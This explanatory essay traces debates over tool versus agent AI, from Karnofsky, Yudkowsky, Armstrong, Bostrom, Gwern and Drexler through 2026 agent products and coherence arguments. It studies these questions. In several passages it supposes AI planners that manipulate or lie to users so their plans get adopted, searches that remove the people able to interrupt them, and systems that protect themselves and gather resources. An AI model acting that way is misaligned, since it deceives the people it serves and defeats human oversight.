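If the program scores messages by how accurate her beliefs are afterward, a small lie that corrects for her habit and a prophecy that ruins her trip tie for the highest score, and the honest message scores lower. If it scores messages by how quickly she gets to the airport, the lie about the coast road scores highest. A ban on false statements would rule out both lies but not the prophecy, because the prophecy comes true once she believes it.

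Choosing words by their consequences creates the pressure to manipulate, even though nobody gave the program a hostile aim. Yudkowsky's example, which he took from the commenter Viliam_Bur, has the same structure. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the machine replies that death is certain and near. The patient commits suicide in despair, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

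Karnofsky's proposal excludes this, as he said in the comments. He restated it using AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. The program would compute the best policy from Hutter's equation, print it, and answer questions about its effects, but it would have no procedure for carrying the policy out. Printing and answering would each use a "fixed algorithm" not driven by a utility function. People would examine the output, adjust the program and try again until the policies looked safe.

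By this point they were discussing the same system. Yudkowsky's reply was partly about AIXI, which predicts only its own sensory inputs and therefore can't represent an aim in the outside world, such as curing a disease. He also worried more generally that it would be hard, though "not unthinkable", to build a superhuman planner that people could understand without the machine reasoning about what they understand.

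Even a plain list of effects requires judgement about what to include, because every action has too many effects to list. Suppose there are two ways to get someone's grandmother out of a burning house, and one of them destroys her music collection. The program will mention the music only if it has learned, or somebody has told it, that people care about music.

This is a real difficulty, but it differs from the pressure to manipulate. A fixed display with a blind spot leaves out the music whether or not that makes the plan more attractive, whereas a display chosen to get plans adopted will tend to leave out the things that would put people off.

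Karnofsky answered that developers routinely deal with such problems, and that Google Maps already shows drivers what they need from calculations they could never read. Yudkowsky brought up the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict which films people would like. The entry blended 107 algorithms, and he thought anyone would struggle to say why it recommended a particular film. Karnofsky guessed that its builders had good interfaces for finding out, but neither he nor Yudkowsky seems to have checked.

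### Armstrong's unstoppable plans

Armstrong's *Tools versus agents*, another reply to Karnofsky, identified the same weakness without relying on a formula. An agent asked to prevent human suffering might kill everyone, whereas a tool would list that plan next to "cure all diseases" and let us choose. But a real list would be long, and its plans would be written as instructions to fund a particular laboratory or email a particular politician, so people would depend entirely on the summaries. Armstrong called the ability to summarise "nearly the entirety of the problem". If a summary counts as good when people later agree that it was, a plan to rewire their minds until they agree scores very well.

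He also argued that a tool would produce only plans that people could not stop, or would not want to stop until too late. If a plan began by killing Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude, people would become suspicious after a death or two and abandon it. The plan wouldn't achieve its goal, so the tool wouldn't propose it. Many of the remaining plans would involve going back to the tool for more advice, or setting it free, because a superintelligent AI is useful for almost any plan.

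Whether this follows depends on how the program scores a plan. If it scores the plan as though people will carry it out to the end, the murderous plan may score highly and appear on the screen, where people can see it and reject it. If it instead predicts what will happen when it *displays* the plan, the murderous plan scores badly, because people will refuse, and a seductive one scores well. Armstrong's conclusion follows only if the program predicts the effects of displaying the plan, or at least forecasts whether people will keep going once they have started.

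Three commenters noticed this. One wrote under Armstrong's post that a tool tries only to report correctly which plans would give a high P, not to produce output that maximises P. Another replied that if a plan's score depends on how operators will respond, the score includes the effects of displaying the plan. A third, under the repost *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, pointed out that the pseudocode doesn't specify whether its prediction function computes what happens if humans implement the action or what happens if the computation itself outputs the action.

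Karnofsky evidently meant the former, since he wrote of predicting the outcome of an action. To be useful, though, such a forecast can't ignore people's reactions altogether, because a plan that takes years depends on what they do along the way. A designer could tell the program to assume that everyone cooperates, but the resulting plans might fail in practice.

One reader thought Armstrong had changed the subject, and suspected that Karnofsky was imagining a tool "both transparent and much less generally powerful" than the one Armstrong was discussing. Armstrong came to think that tool AI was only slightly safer than a free agent, and he preferred to look into oracles.

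### Trouble before anything reaches the screen

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom raised a problem that even an honest display wouldn't solve. Programmers of ordinary software work out how to do a task and write down the method. For harder tasks, they may give the computer a formal test for success and let it search for a solution that passes. He thought trouble could arise at two points.

The solution might pass the test in a way that nobody intended. In an experiment Bostrom describes, a search process had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, without a component that normally seems essential. The resulting circuit worked, but researchers discovered that it was acting as a radio receiver and picking up signals from nearby computers. A tool that displays its solution helps in this case, provided that people understand the solution well enough to object.

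The other danger comes from the search itself. A sophisticated enough search may plan its own work, including where to look first, what data to gather and how to use the available hardware. It might then hit on a plan that begins with acquiring more computers and getting rid of the people who could interrupt it. If the software carries out that plan, the harm comes before anyone sees an answer. Karnofsky's split between calculating and executing works only if the software does nothing but calculate before it gives an answer, whereas in Bostrom's scenario it also acts during the search.

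Karnofsky had partly guarded against Bostrom's concern by fixing the data set and the list of actions. A search that can only compare routes on a stored map has no way to acquire a computer. Bostrom's scenario requires someone to have given the search, deliberately or by accident, the ability to choose steps that affect the outside world. The oscillator case suggests that such accidents are possible, because the experimenters never meant the circuit to use the nearby computers. But that search only exploited a physical connection its designers had overlooked, which doesn't show that searches in general start to manage their own resources. In 2014 there was little evidence either way.

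Bostrom had other worries about oracles. As Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* summarises them, an oracle might use its answers to steer users towards easy questions, or it might change the world to make questions about the world easier to answer. Like Omohundro's self-protection drive, these worries depend on a score that covers future answers, and Karnofsky's tool has no such score.

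### The argument without "tool"

Stated without the words "tool", "agent" and "oracle", Karnofsky's position is roughly that people can build a program that finds excellent plans in any field and shows them by a fixed method, without carrying them out. He thinks this program would be much less dangerous than one that carries out its own plans, and that developers will probably build it first. Yudkowsky's position is that a program able to out-plan humanity would use methods its makers don't understand and produce plans nobody can check. He also thinks explaining the plans would require the program to model the reader, so making it safe would take mostly the same skills as making any other AGI safe.

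Karnofsky and Yudkowsky could each have accepted much of what the other said. Karnofsky had no reason to defend a program that picks explanations for their effect on the reader, because his definition of tool AI excludes it. Yudkowsky never argued that a program using a fixed template to explain its results would try to deceive anyone. To that extent they were using "tool AI" for different kinds of program, and the disease example counts against only one kind.

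They also needed to separate the question of safety from the question of the institute's value. In much of his reply, Yudkowsky argues that building a planning Oracle would also require Friendly AI specialists, which could be true even if planning Oracles were much safer than agents.

Two disagreements survive the ban on the words, and both are factual.

The first is whether people can keep planning apart from acting when the planner is very capable. They can with a route planner, but with a machine that invents its own methods, it depends on whether the search can run without affecting anything outside the machine and whether a fixed display can convey plans that people couldn't have devised. Yudkowsky gave good reasons to expect trouble with the display, and Bostrom described a way for the search to go wrong, but neither showed that the separation must fail. Karnofsky didn't show that it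 would hold either, since he extrapolated from software whose output people can mostly judge for themselves, which is the feature most likely to disappear as the machine gets better. The proposal relies on people gaining something when a human approves an AI's suggestion, and Yudkowsky admitted that he hadn't made much progress on saying precisely what they gain.

The second is whether developers will build programs that only give advice by default. Karnofsky said that practically all software could run that way and usually did. Yudkowsky replied with a list of software that acts without asking: a computer reallocates its memory, a car adjusts its fuel mixture, factory robots move, and high-frequency trading programs buy shares in microseconds. He said people notice the software that talks to them and forget the rest. He also said that pioneers of AI such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky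 had not come up with tools as the obvious safe design. A commenter countered that two well-known researchers, Andrew Ng and Jeff Hawkins, thought tool AI was the most likely approach.

Yudkowsky's list refutes the claim that software normally makes suggestions and waits. It is weaker evidence that software normally does what Karnofsky's "agent" does. A fuel controller mostly follows rules that engineers worked out in advance, so it acts without searching for the best action, and Karnofsky's two-step definition doesn't cover it. The trading program comes closest to Karnofsky's agent, because it may well compare possible trades and then make one. Its developer might also leave the human out because nobody can approve a trade in a microsecond.

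Karnofsky accepted that AGI might need a different approach from normal software, and asked for examples of existing programs where building, inspecting and adjusting had failed and developers had to prove safety in advance. A commenter offered cryptographic libraries and the Space Shuttle's navigation code. In both, a mistake would be too harmful for developers to rely on learning from it, and Yudkowsky thought the same was true of AGI.

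Clearer terms would have changed the conclusion only modestly. The case for tools looks strong when people can check the plans and the program has no way to act, and much weaker otherwise. Neither Karnofsky nor Yudkowsky thought a superhuman planner would be harmless, even if it only displayed its plans. They disagreed about how much protection displaying the plans would give, and about what developers would choose to build, which could be checked over time.

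## Were tool AIs bound to be replaced by agent AIs?

Karnofsky expected developers to build programs that only give advice, at least by default. In the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that developers would go on to build agents. The "want" in the title is a figure of speech for the pressure on developers and users, who gain by letting software do more. Gwern expected agents to replace tools because systems that act are worth more money and also become more intelligent.

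Gwern uses "tool AI" much as Karnofsky did. An example is a program that predicts which chemicals would make useful drugs and leaves the trials to doctors. Gwern defines an agent AI as one that acts on its own and learns by reinforcement learning. A system can have one of these properties without the other, and Gwern later adds a third to the definition.

### The price of waiting for a person

The economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much faster a process gets when only part of it speeds up. If a trading program takes one second to choose a trade and a person then takes one second to approve it, making the program ten times faster cuts the total from 2 seconds to 1.1, so the firm trades about 1.8 times as fast. A program that took no time would only double the speed, because the person would still need a second.

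In general, if people take up a share *h* of the original time and the rest becomes *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*). This factor is always below 1/*h*, which is 2 when people take half the time. As the software improves, a firm gains more by removing the person.

The person may also make the results worse. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from moves the program suggested. By about 2007, players increasingly lost games through their own errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People who rarely overrule a machine also lose the skill to do it well.

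Gwern granted that regulation or fear of disasters might slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but thought the pressure to adopt them would always be there, because customers mostly want results. An investor, for example, has little use for excellent advice about a stock to hold for a few microseconds, because a person can't act on it that quickly.

The speed limit applies when a person must approve each step before the next one starts. If a firm instead sets a spending limit in advance, or checks one trade in a hundred, it loses very little time, but a bad trade can go through before anyone looks. Gwern's example is Knight Capital, a trading firm whose software went wrong and ran up losses faster than people could find the fault.

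### Choosing what to learn from

The argument about intelligence is less obvious. A system learns more, Gwern says, if it can choose its own data, calculations and experiments.

If a laboratory wants to find at which of 1,024 temperature settings a glue starts to fail, testing settings at random will probably take several hundred tests to find the exact one. If it tests the middle setting first, then the middle of whichever half must contain the answer, and so on, it needs only ten tests, because halving 1,024 ten times leaves 1. Gwern cites a similar theoretical result. On a simple problem, the number of examples needed to get the error down to ε grows like 1/ε if they are chosen at random, but only like log(1/ε) if they are chosen well.

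Letting a program choose which calculations to run helps for a similar reason. Most parts of most problems are easy, so a program that can stop early on a clear photograph has more time for a blurry one.

Experiments matter most when success is rare. A robot arm moving at random almost never picks anything up, so a data set of random movements may contain no successes to learn from. An arm that tries its best guess, observes the result and adjusts will learn to pick things up much sooner. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, first reached professional strength by learning to predict human moves. It then surpassed all human players by playing against itself. Human games also contain few terrible positions, because good players avoid them, so a program that has only seen those games may play badly in one.

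Gwern admitted that agent AIs are harder to build, can take far more computation to train and sometimes need more data, but expected them to perform better in the end.

### A proof about the best case

Gwern also offers a "trivial proof". An agent can do everything a tool can do, since it can choose only to communicate. The agent's best option is therefore never worse than the tool's, and it is better when acting helps.

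Gwern assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting, and that it looks far enough ahead to benefit from its exploration. Gwern also notes that a reader could accept all this and still think tool AIs and agent AIs equally intelligent.

The proof compares the best possible tool with the best possible agent, so it shows little about how the systems people build will perform. Suppose a tool earns its owner 10 on every task. An agent earns 12 when it acts well, but on 2% of tasks it makes a mistake that loses 200. Its average is 0.98 × 12 − 0.02 × 200 = 7.76, which is worse than the tool's. A perfectly reliable agent would avoid those mistakes, but learning to avoid them takes training, and the proof doesn't count the resources that training uses.

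The argument also leaves out danger. An employee with a key to the safe can do everything that an employee without one can do, including leave the safe alone, but employers are still careful about who gets a key because someone who has one could steal from the safe.

### Actions all the way down

"Agent" covers at least three things in Gwern's essay, and different arguments depend on different ones.

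| What makes it an agent | A system that qualifies only in this sense | What the sense supports |
|---|---|---|
| It affects the outside world without a person carrying out each step | A car's fuel controller that follows fixed rules | Removing people saves time |
| It chooses its own data or internal calculations | An image classifier that concentrates on part of a photograph and prints a label | Choosing well makes learning and calculation more efficient |
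| It learned by reinforcement learning | A program that learned from rewards to rate chess positions and now applies a fixed formula | Trial and error can find strategies missing from human examples |

The second sense is by far the broadest. Many neural networks use attention, a mechanism that gives some parts of the input more weight than others. When a translation program chooses a verb ending, for instance, it can give most weight to the subject of the sentence. Gwern writes that "it's actions all the way down" and counts this weighting as an action, along with deciding how long to compute and which training examples to use next.

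Much of the evidence that agents are more intelligent concerns these internal choices. Karnofsky's tool could make all of them and still leave people to carry out the actions. In the glue example, a program can choose all ten temperatures while a technician runs every test. So an argument that goes from "networks with attention do better" to "agents do better" to "people will let software act unsupervised" uses "agent" in two senses, first for a system that makes internal choices and then for one that acts without supervision.

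Gwern tries to connect the senses by arguing that there is no sharp boundary between an algorithm and its environment, only layers, and that a system can do more when it controls more of them. That may be true, but developers can still choose which layer to stop at, and they have good reason to treat sending an email differently from deciding how much weight to give a word. The connection is strongest for experiments, since a robot arm can't learn much about gripping without trying to grip. Even then, a developer can let the arm learn in a laboratory and sell a version that no longer changes.

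Gwern goes further and calls Google Maps, Karnofsky's favourite example of a tool, a "secret agent". Drivers follow its directions and so change the traffic it measures. Google presumably also tests different versions on users and keeps the ones that people use more. Together, the software and the company learn by trial and error from their effects on drivers, even though the program only displays routes.

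YouTube provides better evidence for this kind of change. It used to recommend videos by predicting what people would watch next, then switched to reinforcement learning that accounted for each recommendation's later effects. Gwern quotes the lead researcher saying in a 2019 talk that this was YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years, and that the system could "lead the users toward a different state". The viewer still decides whether to click, but the program now picks what to show partly for its effect on the viewer, which Karnofsky wanted to exclude. Commercial pressure can therefore make a program stop presenting options neutrally long before it takes the decision away from the human.

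### Drexler's services

The engineer K. Eric Drexler made the most developed case that agents were not inevitable. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposed that AI could become as capable as anyone feared without any single system resembling a mind with goals. He called the result "comprehensive AI services".

A service performs a limited task with limited resources in a limited time. His main example is translation. A superb translator might need to know a lot about history, chemistry and psychology, but its job ends when it has produced the translation. Taking over more computers or planning for next year would only waste effort.

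General ability comes from combining services, including one that develops new services. Someone who wants a bridge could describe it to a system that turns the request into a specification. Other systems would propose, simulate and score designs, and people would choose one. If the project needed a test that no existing system could perform, a development service would build a system for it. Drexler points out that human organisations already split up large projects like this, without anyone in them having to understand everything.

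In this picture, agents are one kind of product among others. A self-driving car, for example, acts by itself because its buyer wants it to. Drexler denied that anyone needs one general agent behind all the products, since services could do whatever it could do for a customer. To improve itself, such an agent would need the same development machinery inside it, where people would find that machinery harder to inspect and test.

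Drexler also answered the speed argument. People can take part in a process, set its objectives or watch it for signs of trouble, and only taking part has to slow each step down. AI research could therefore run very fast while people steered and monitored it from outside. In Amdahl's formula, *h* falls close to zero, but people can still intervene if they notice a problem in time. Drexler made this claim only about basic research, and he expected people to stay much more involved in applications that affect the world directly.

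He separated tactical decisions from strategic ones. Missile defence and high-frequency trading reward speed, so he expected machines to take them over. Long-term strategic decisions can usually wait while someone reads a list of options. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so leaders would gain little by giving up the final choice.

To avoid the persuasive plans that worried Armstrong, Drexler proposed scoring advice as though the client will follow it. Suppose one plan would bring a client 100 if she adopted it, but it sounds dull, so there is only a 30% chance that she will. Another would bring her 60, and there is a 90% chance that she will adopt it. An adviser scored on expected results would choose the second plan, which scores 54 to the first plan's 30, but could score even higher by lying to make the first irresistible. If the score is instead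 the result *assuming she accepts*, the plans get 100 and 60 however the adviser describes them, so lying gains nothing. Drexler warned that companies competing for users might still end up selling the most seductive advice, as YouTube's change would suggest.

Drexler wrote that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, that advanced services would make such agents easier to build, and that somebody would probably build one unless people actively prevented it. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* explains that Drexler hoped people would by then have extremely capable services to help contain the agent. Drexler and Gwern therefore agreed that agents would come, but disagreed about whether agents would outperform everything else and what the world would look like when they arrived.

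### Can the services stay separate?

Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, summed up the main objection as a dilemma: more powerful individual services are harder to make safe, but weaker ones are harder to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent.

Many tasks are hard to divide between separate services. Ngo's example was writing his own post, which required an overall impression of Drexler's ideas that he kept in mind and revised throughout. He couldn't see how one service could hold that understanding while another did the writing. Services that need similar abilities might also work better as one system, especially if it could learn new tasks as quickly as people do.

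Ngo also expected AIs to replace human decision-makers. If a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategy, or on another AI's way of carrying it out, the company has little reason to keep the executive. The combined AI system might then receive an open-ended instruction such as "maximise shareholder value". Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

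He also complained that a fuzzy idea of "service" had replaced a fuzzy idea of general AI. If a service can be anything that does useful computation, each lobe of the human brain provides one, and a collection of services can be just as dangerous as a person. Drexler's argument depends on the narrower meaning, in which people know what each service is for and when it should stop. Whether such services can do everything is then a question of engineering and cost.

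Language models settled part of the question. By 2023 Drexler accepted that a single model could do many jobs he had expected to need separate systems, and that this made general agents look easier to build than he had thought. He kept his claim about how people would use the models. In a later retrospective, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he argued that so-called agentic products mostly organise work on particular tasks and don't pursue goals of their own. He also wrote that the classic arguments about self-preservation and gathering resources are often correct for systems that persistently pursue unbounded goals, but he disputed the assumption that very capable systems must pursue goals in that way.

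### Opposite verdicts in 2023

The forum post *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* appeared in 2023, eleven years after Karnofsky's critique. ChatGPT was a few months old, and programmers were starting to connect language models to software that let the models take several steps in a row.

One reader credited Karnofsky with more or less foreseeing generative AI, but thought Gwern was winning because people were turning these models into agents as fast as they could. Another reader, answering the same question elsewhere, thought both sides had been fairly wrong, because single systems had become more general than Karnofsky's side expected but were hardly agents at all. A third thought the technology was plainly heading towards the kind of agent that Yudkowsky's institute had feared.

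The three didn't disagree about what ChatGPT could do. The first was looking at what developers were trying to build, the second at what the models had done so far, and the third at where things would end up. Without the word "agent", they had little to argue about in 2023 except the forecast. One reader, who gave a usable test of that forecast, would admit to having been very wrong if, five years later, the most advanced systems still couldn't take long series of actions without people and nobody had coordinated to prevent it. Systems could take such series of actions well before the five years were up.

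In 2017 Nate Soares, an alignment researcher, used the task of filling a cauldron to show how hard it is to give a machine a common-sense goal. A commenter on the 2023 post imagined a robot, run by a language model, that fills the cauldron when told to, doesn't flood the room and stops if asked. That robot acts on the world, so it is an agent in the sense used in the economic argument, but it isn't much like the relentless planner in Soares's example. Another commenter replied that none of this matters if someone trains a "hyperdesperate superplanning simplewanter". Both could be right, because letting software act and giving it one overriding aim are separate decisions.

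### What companies were selling by late 2026

OpenAI moved beyond chat in stages. *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) announced a system with its own computer that could, for example, plan a Japanese breakfast and buy the ingredients. The commercial reasoning was close to Gwern's. The OpenAI executive Fidji Simo wrote in *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI* that with chat "you still have to give specific instructions", and that users have to know what the AI can do.

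In September 2026 OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*, presented them as competition for a similar product from Meta. A Dot keeps working after the user closes the app. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (2026) says that Dots take on "ongoing responsibilities" and look for ways to help before anyone asks. For example, a Dot might detect that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, check the shop's price-match policy and start a refund request.

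But Dots starts the request only "once you approve", and Ortiz (2026) says in *Dots opens up* that purchases need approval too. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents*, described Dots as working "without any supervision or assistance", which is roughly true of the searching and comparing but not of the spending.

Products for businesses follow a similar pattern. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches workspace agents* describes agents that keep working while their users are offline but can ask for approval. In July, OpenAI (2026) introduced Presence, whose agents "take approved actions" and pass some cases on. At some laboratories, AI models write most of the code and engineers direct the work.

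Amdahl's law helps explain why approvals have survived at these points. If an agent searches for an hour and its owner takes a minute to approve the purchase, the approval takes 1/61 of the total time, and removing it would save very little. If the search takes only a minute, the approval takes half the time. So the pressure Gwern described is weak now for many personal errands, and will grow as the software gets faster, unless people still think a minute is worth spending to keep control of their money.

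Cost, which the short proof left out, also mattered. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Ortiz that Dots went first to subscribers on the more expensive Pro plan partly because they needed so much computation. That plan starts at $100 a month (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). About two months later, efficiency improvements let OpenAI include Dots in the $20 plan, so cost delayed wider use only briefly.

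Gwern correctly predicted that AIs would move toward acting in the world. Karnofsky's default described the chatbots of 2023 fairly well, but developers didn't stay with it. Drexler has so far been right that people would keep some of the important decisions, although keeping people in charge of refunds is much easier than keeping them in charge of a company or a war.

Gwern was right about internal choices, but almost trivially. Language models use attention throughout, even when they only answer questions, so his success here is no evidence of whether anyone will let them act.

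Gwern was partly right about reinforcement learning. Gwern expected systems that learned only from fixed data to fall behind, but language models gained a wide range of abilities by predicting text people had already written. In a later addition to the essay, Gwern notes how well GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, could imitate agents after learning only to predict text. Developers then added reinforcement learning to language models, so trial and error mattered, but most of the models' range came from predicting text.

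### Do tools "naturally evolve toward agency"?

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a survey meant as a textbook chapter, still treats the shift from tools to agents as inevitable, despite these distinctions. It says that "tools naturally evolve toward agency" because complex real-world tasks require it. It defines agency by behaviour, as consistently steering towards particular outcomes despite obstacles, so a chess program has agency if it reliably reaches checkmate whatever its opponent does.

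Two of their examples, borrowed from Gwern, don't show that people need goal-directed systems. In one, a person wants to find an old photograph, which an ordinary search program can do. In the other, an investor would rather have money than advice. The investor needs a system that trades, but one with fixed rules would do, and it might not pursue any goal. They also change the distinction between tools and agents again. They count "send this email" as a job for a tool, although sending an email is an action, and "increase customer satisfaction" as a job for an agent. By that standard, Karnofsky's planner, which would work out how to increase satisfaction and then wait for permission, is hard to place.

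Without the words "tool" and "agent", the sentence contains two claims. The first is that companies will increasingly sell software that works for long periods towards an assigned result without step-by-step instructions, because customers will pay for it. The products of 2026 support this well. The second is that complex tasks can't get done any other way. This claim is much weaker, since organisations have always done complex work with budgets, reviews and signatures, and OpenAI's agents stop for approval before they buy anything.

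Grey and Segerie attribute the change from tool AIs to agent AIs to "inexorable economic incentives rather than deliberate choice". Gwern was more careful, and allowed that law or fear of disaster could stop it. Somebody at OpenAI decided that a Dot should ask before spending money, and a company or a legislature could decide the same about other actions. Such a rule will hold agents back more as they get faster, which is a reason to expect pressure against it but doesn't show that the rule must be dropped.

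## Does consistent choice make a system goal-directed?

Gwern expected developers to build agents because customers would pay for them. Other writers tried to reach a similar conclusion without assuming anything about customers. Their coherence argument was that a very capable system won't keep making choices that defeat one another, so it will behave like an expected-utility maximiser, always picking the option with the highest probability-weighted score. It will then protect itself and gather resources, like Omohundro's chess robot. If the argument worked, even a tool AI would become dangerous once it was capable enough.

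Critics replied that the mathematics does not imply that a system is "goal-directed". In this debate the word usually means that a system steers towards certain outcomes across varied circumstances, whatever goes on inside it.

### Three dollars a round

Suppose a shopping program has a quince and ten dollars. It prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples, and it will pay a dollar to swap its fruit for one it prefers.

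| Trade | Fruit afterwards | Money afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Quince | $10 |
| Pays $1 to swap the quince for a pear | Pear | $9 |
| Pays $1 to swap the pear for an apple | Apple | $8 |
| Pays $1 to swap the apple for a quince | Quince | $7 |

The program agreed to every trade, yet it has the same fruit as before and three dollars less. After two more rounds it will have one dollar left. Economists call this a money pump. The fruit example comes from *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a summary of the debate by the research group AI Impacts. The summary adds that the lost dollars could have bought more fruit.

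Now suppose the program values an apple at $6, a pear at $4 and a quince at $2. It will pay a dollar to swap a quince for a pear, and another dollar to swap the pear for an apple. Then it will stop, because it values the apple more than a quince.

### What the theorem assumes

A ranking is enough for choosing between fruits, but choosing between gambles takes more. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out what more it takes. They assumed four things about a chooser's preferences:

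- **Completeness.** Given any two gambles, the chooser prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** Someone who likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as water, likes tea at least as much as water.
- **Independence.** Someone who prefers tea to coffee also prefers a 50% chance of tea to a 50% chance of coffee, provided that the other 50% brings the same drink in both cases.
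- **Continuity.** If coffee ranks between tea and water, some gamble between tea and water is better than coffee, and some other such gamble is worse.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences between gambles meet four conditions (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence) exactly when we can assign each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the chooser always prefers the gamble with the higher probability-weighted average utility.

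The numbers come from the preferences. We can score tea at 1 and water at 0. If a drinker is indifferent between getting coffee for sure and a 70% chance of tea (with water otherwise), coffee scores 0.7. She must therefore prefer coffee to a coin toss between tea and water, which averages 0.5.

The theorem has no premise about money pumps and no conclusion about survival or power. It also does not specify what counts as an outcome, and much of the later argument was about that.

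### From wasted money to AI risk

Yudkowsky gave the best-known alignment version of the argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, a 2019 LessWrong essay, after making the same case in earlier talks and articles. He argued that several theorems point to the same conclusion: if you aren't "shooting yourself in the foot", other people can describe your choices as maximising expected utility.

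One of his examples is a hospital administrator with a limited budget. Suppose she spends $500,000 on a treatment that saves one patient and refuses five treatments that would each cost $100,000 and save one patient. If she cares only about how many people live, this is a waste, because the same money could have saved four more. To avoid this kind of waste, she has to act as if she had a single price for a life, buying every treatment below it and none above it, even if she finds the idea of such a price repugnant.

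Her original plan was a *dominated strategy*, meaning that another available strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah used this idea to set out the risk argument in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), before attacking it. It goes roughly like this:

1. Any system that departs from expected-utility theory is following a dominated strategy.
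2. If people could spot such a mistake in a system much smarter than they are, the system could spot it too, and would fix it if that was worth the trouble.
3. So the system will look to people like an expected-utility maximiser.
4. Expected-utility maximisers are dangerous, because they protect themselves and gather resources, and a slightly wrong utility function can lead to catastrophe.

One reviewer of Shah's post disagreed with this reading of Yudkowsky, taking him to mean only that *if* a system is goal-directed, expected-utility theory is the right way to model it. Shah answered that he used to hear the unconditional version often, and that readers came away with it whatever Yudkowsky had intended.

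### A robot that only twitches

Shah objected that step 3 rules out nothing. Suppose a random-number generator controls a robot's motors, and the robot lies on the floor and twitches left, then right. If the utility function assigns 1 to the history "left, then right" and 0 to every other history, the robot has achieved the highest possible score, so it is a perfect expected-utility maximiser. Anyone can write such a utility function afterwards for any behaviour of any system.

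Shah's formula awards a point for each step at which the robot follows its actual pattern of behavior. A commenter who had helped write an earlier paper with the same construction noticed that this pattern may not earn the most points. Suppose the robot's third twitch will break it and end the game. Following the pattern then earns three points, but a system trying to maximize points would skip that twitch, losing one point and collecting many more later. The formula can be fixed by giving no points after the first departure from the pattern, or by scoring the history as a whole.

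The robot that twitches at random is easy to confuse with one that tries to twitch as much as possible, but only the second might guard its power supply and stockpile spare parts. If the random robot breaks down tomorrow, the utility function that fits its behavior assigns the highest utility to breaking down tomorrow.

Shah was disputing the claim that a system's intelligence *alone* lets us infer that it has goals. To the objection that the twitching robot isn't intelligent, he replied that it could contain an excellent model of the world that has no effect on its movements. He "wholeheartedly" agreed that nobody would build such a robot, but pointed out that this is a fact about builders. He left open the claim that people are likely to build goal-directed systems, and discussed it separately.

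Step 4 fails for similar reasons. Suppose a utility function of this odd kind wrongly gives 1 instead of 0 to a history in which somebody stubs a toe. The result of this slight error is a stubbed toe. Slight errors become catastrophic when a system pushes hard towards some broad state of affairs, but the argument was supposed to prove that the system does this.

### Snapshots and histories

The fruit program seemed to be plainly irrational, so it's worth asking how Shah's construction rescues it. If its utility depends only on the fruit and money it has at the end, and each dollar counts as 1, its three trades require:

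- u(pear) − u(quince) > 1
- u(apple) − u(pear) > 1
- u(quince) − u(apple) > 1

Adding these inequalities gives 0 > 3, so no such utility function exists. But if utility can depend on the whole history, going round in circles may itself have utility for the program, so the trades may be worth the three dollars it paid.

Limiting utility to snapshots of the world therefore lets the theory rule out some behavior. It doesn't by itself rule out the twitching robot, which might be indifferent between all snapshots. The twitching is wasteful only if we assume that the robot cares about something the twitching uses up, such as battery charge.

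The limit to snapshots also excludes too much. In an example by Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, a traveller pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. Judged by snapshots, she is back where she started and two fares poorer, so the airline has pumped her for money, but the whole history includes a holiday. People also care about keeping promises and about how they win, and a single snapshot leaves these out unless it contains a record of the past, in which case it amounts to a history again.

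Ngo examined this choice in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) and concluded that Shah was broadly right, but that the issue was more complex than Shah had suggested. He later added that he was no longer confident in the two definitions his post relied on.

Even a utility function over snapshots doesn't guarantee that a system will grab resources. A system whose utility depends only on whether a certain lamp is on at noon may have little use for a second power station. The alignment researcher Alex Turner later proved that, for most random assignments of rewards to states, the best long-run policy steers towards positions that keep more final states within reach, though some assignments still favour twitching. To apply this result to a real AI, we need some reason to think that its training resembles random assignment in the relevant way.

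### Whether the description helps

Ronny Fernandez accepted Shah's logic but thought Shah had missed a connection. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), Fernandez proposed that a system is goal-directed when modelling it as an expected-utility maximiser is the *best* way to predict what it does.

A program that predicts the twitching robot could just print "twitch" over and over. A program that instead modeled the entire world, worked out the effects of every possible movement, and selected the one that leads to the history with utility 1 would be much longer and no more accurate. Assuming a goal is often more useful for predicting a strong chess program, because asking what you would do if you wanted to win is much quicker than tracing the code by hand.

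This test classifies Shah's robot and a chess program differently, as most people would want. Fernandez also expected systems that pass it to usually seek computing power and survival.

Shah replied that passing the test doesn't show that a system is dangerous. Many people without technical training, including some of his relatives, predict their laptops best by treating them as having aims, and nobody thinks the laptops will take over the world. Another reader observed that you would have to work out how a new design behaves before you could apply the test, and by then you could check directly whether it would deceive people. Researchers have since tried to turn the idea into formal measures. The test does little to repair the coherence argument, because it identifies goal-directed systems without giving a reason to expect capable systems to be goal-directed.

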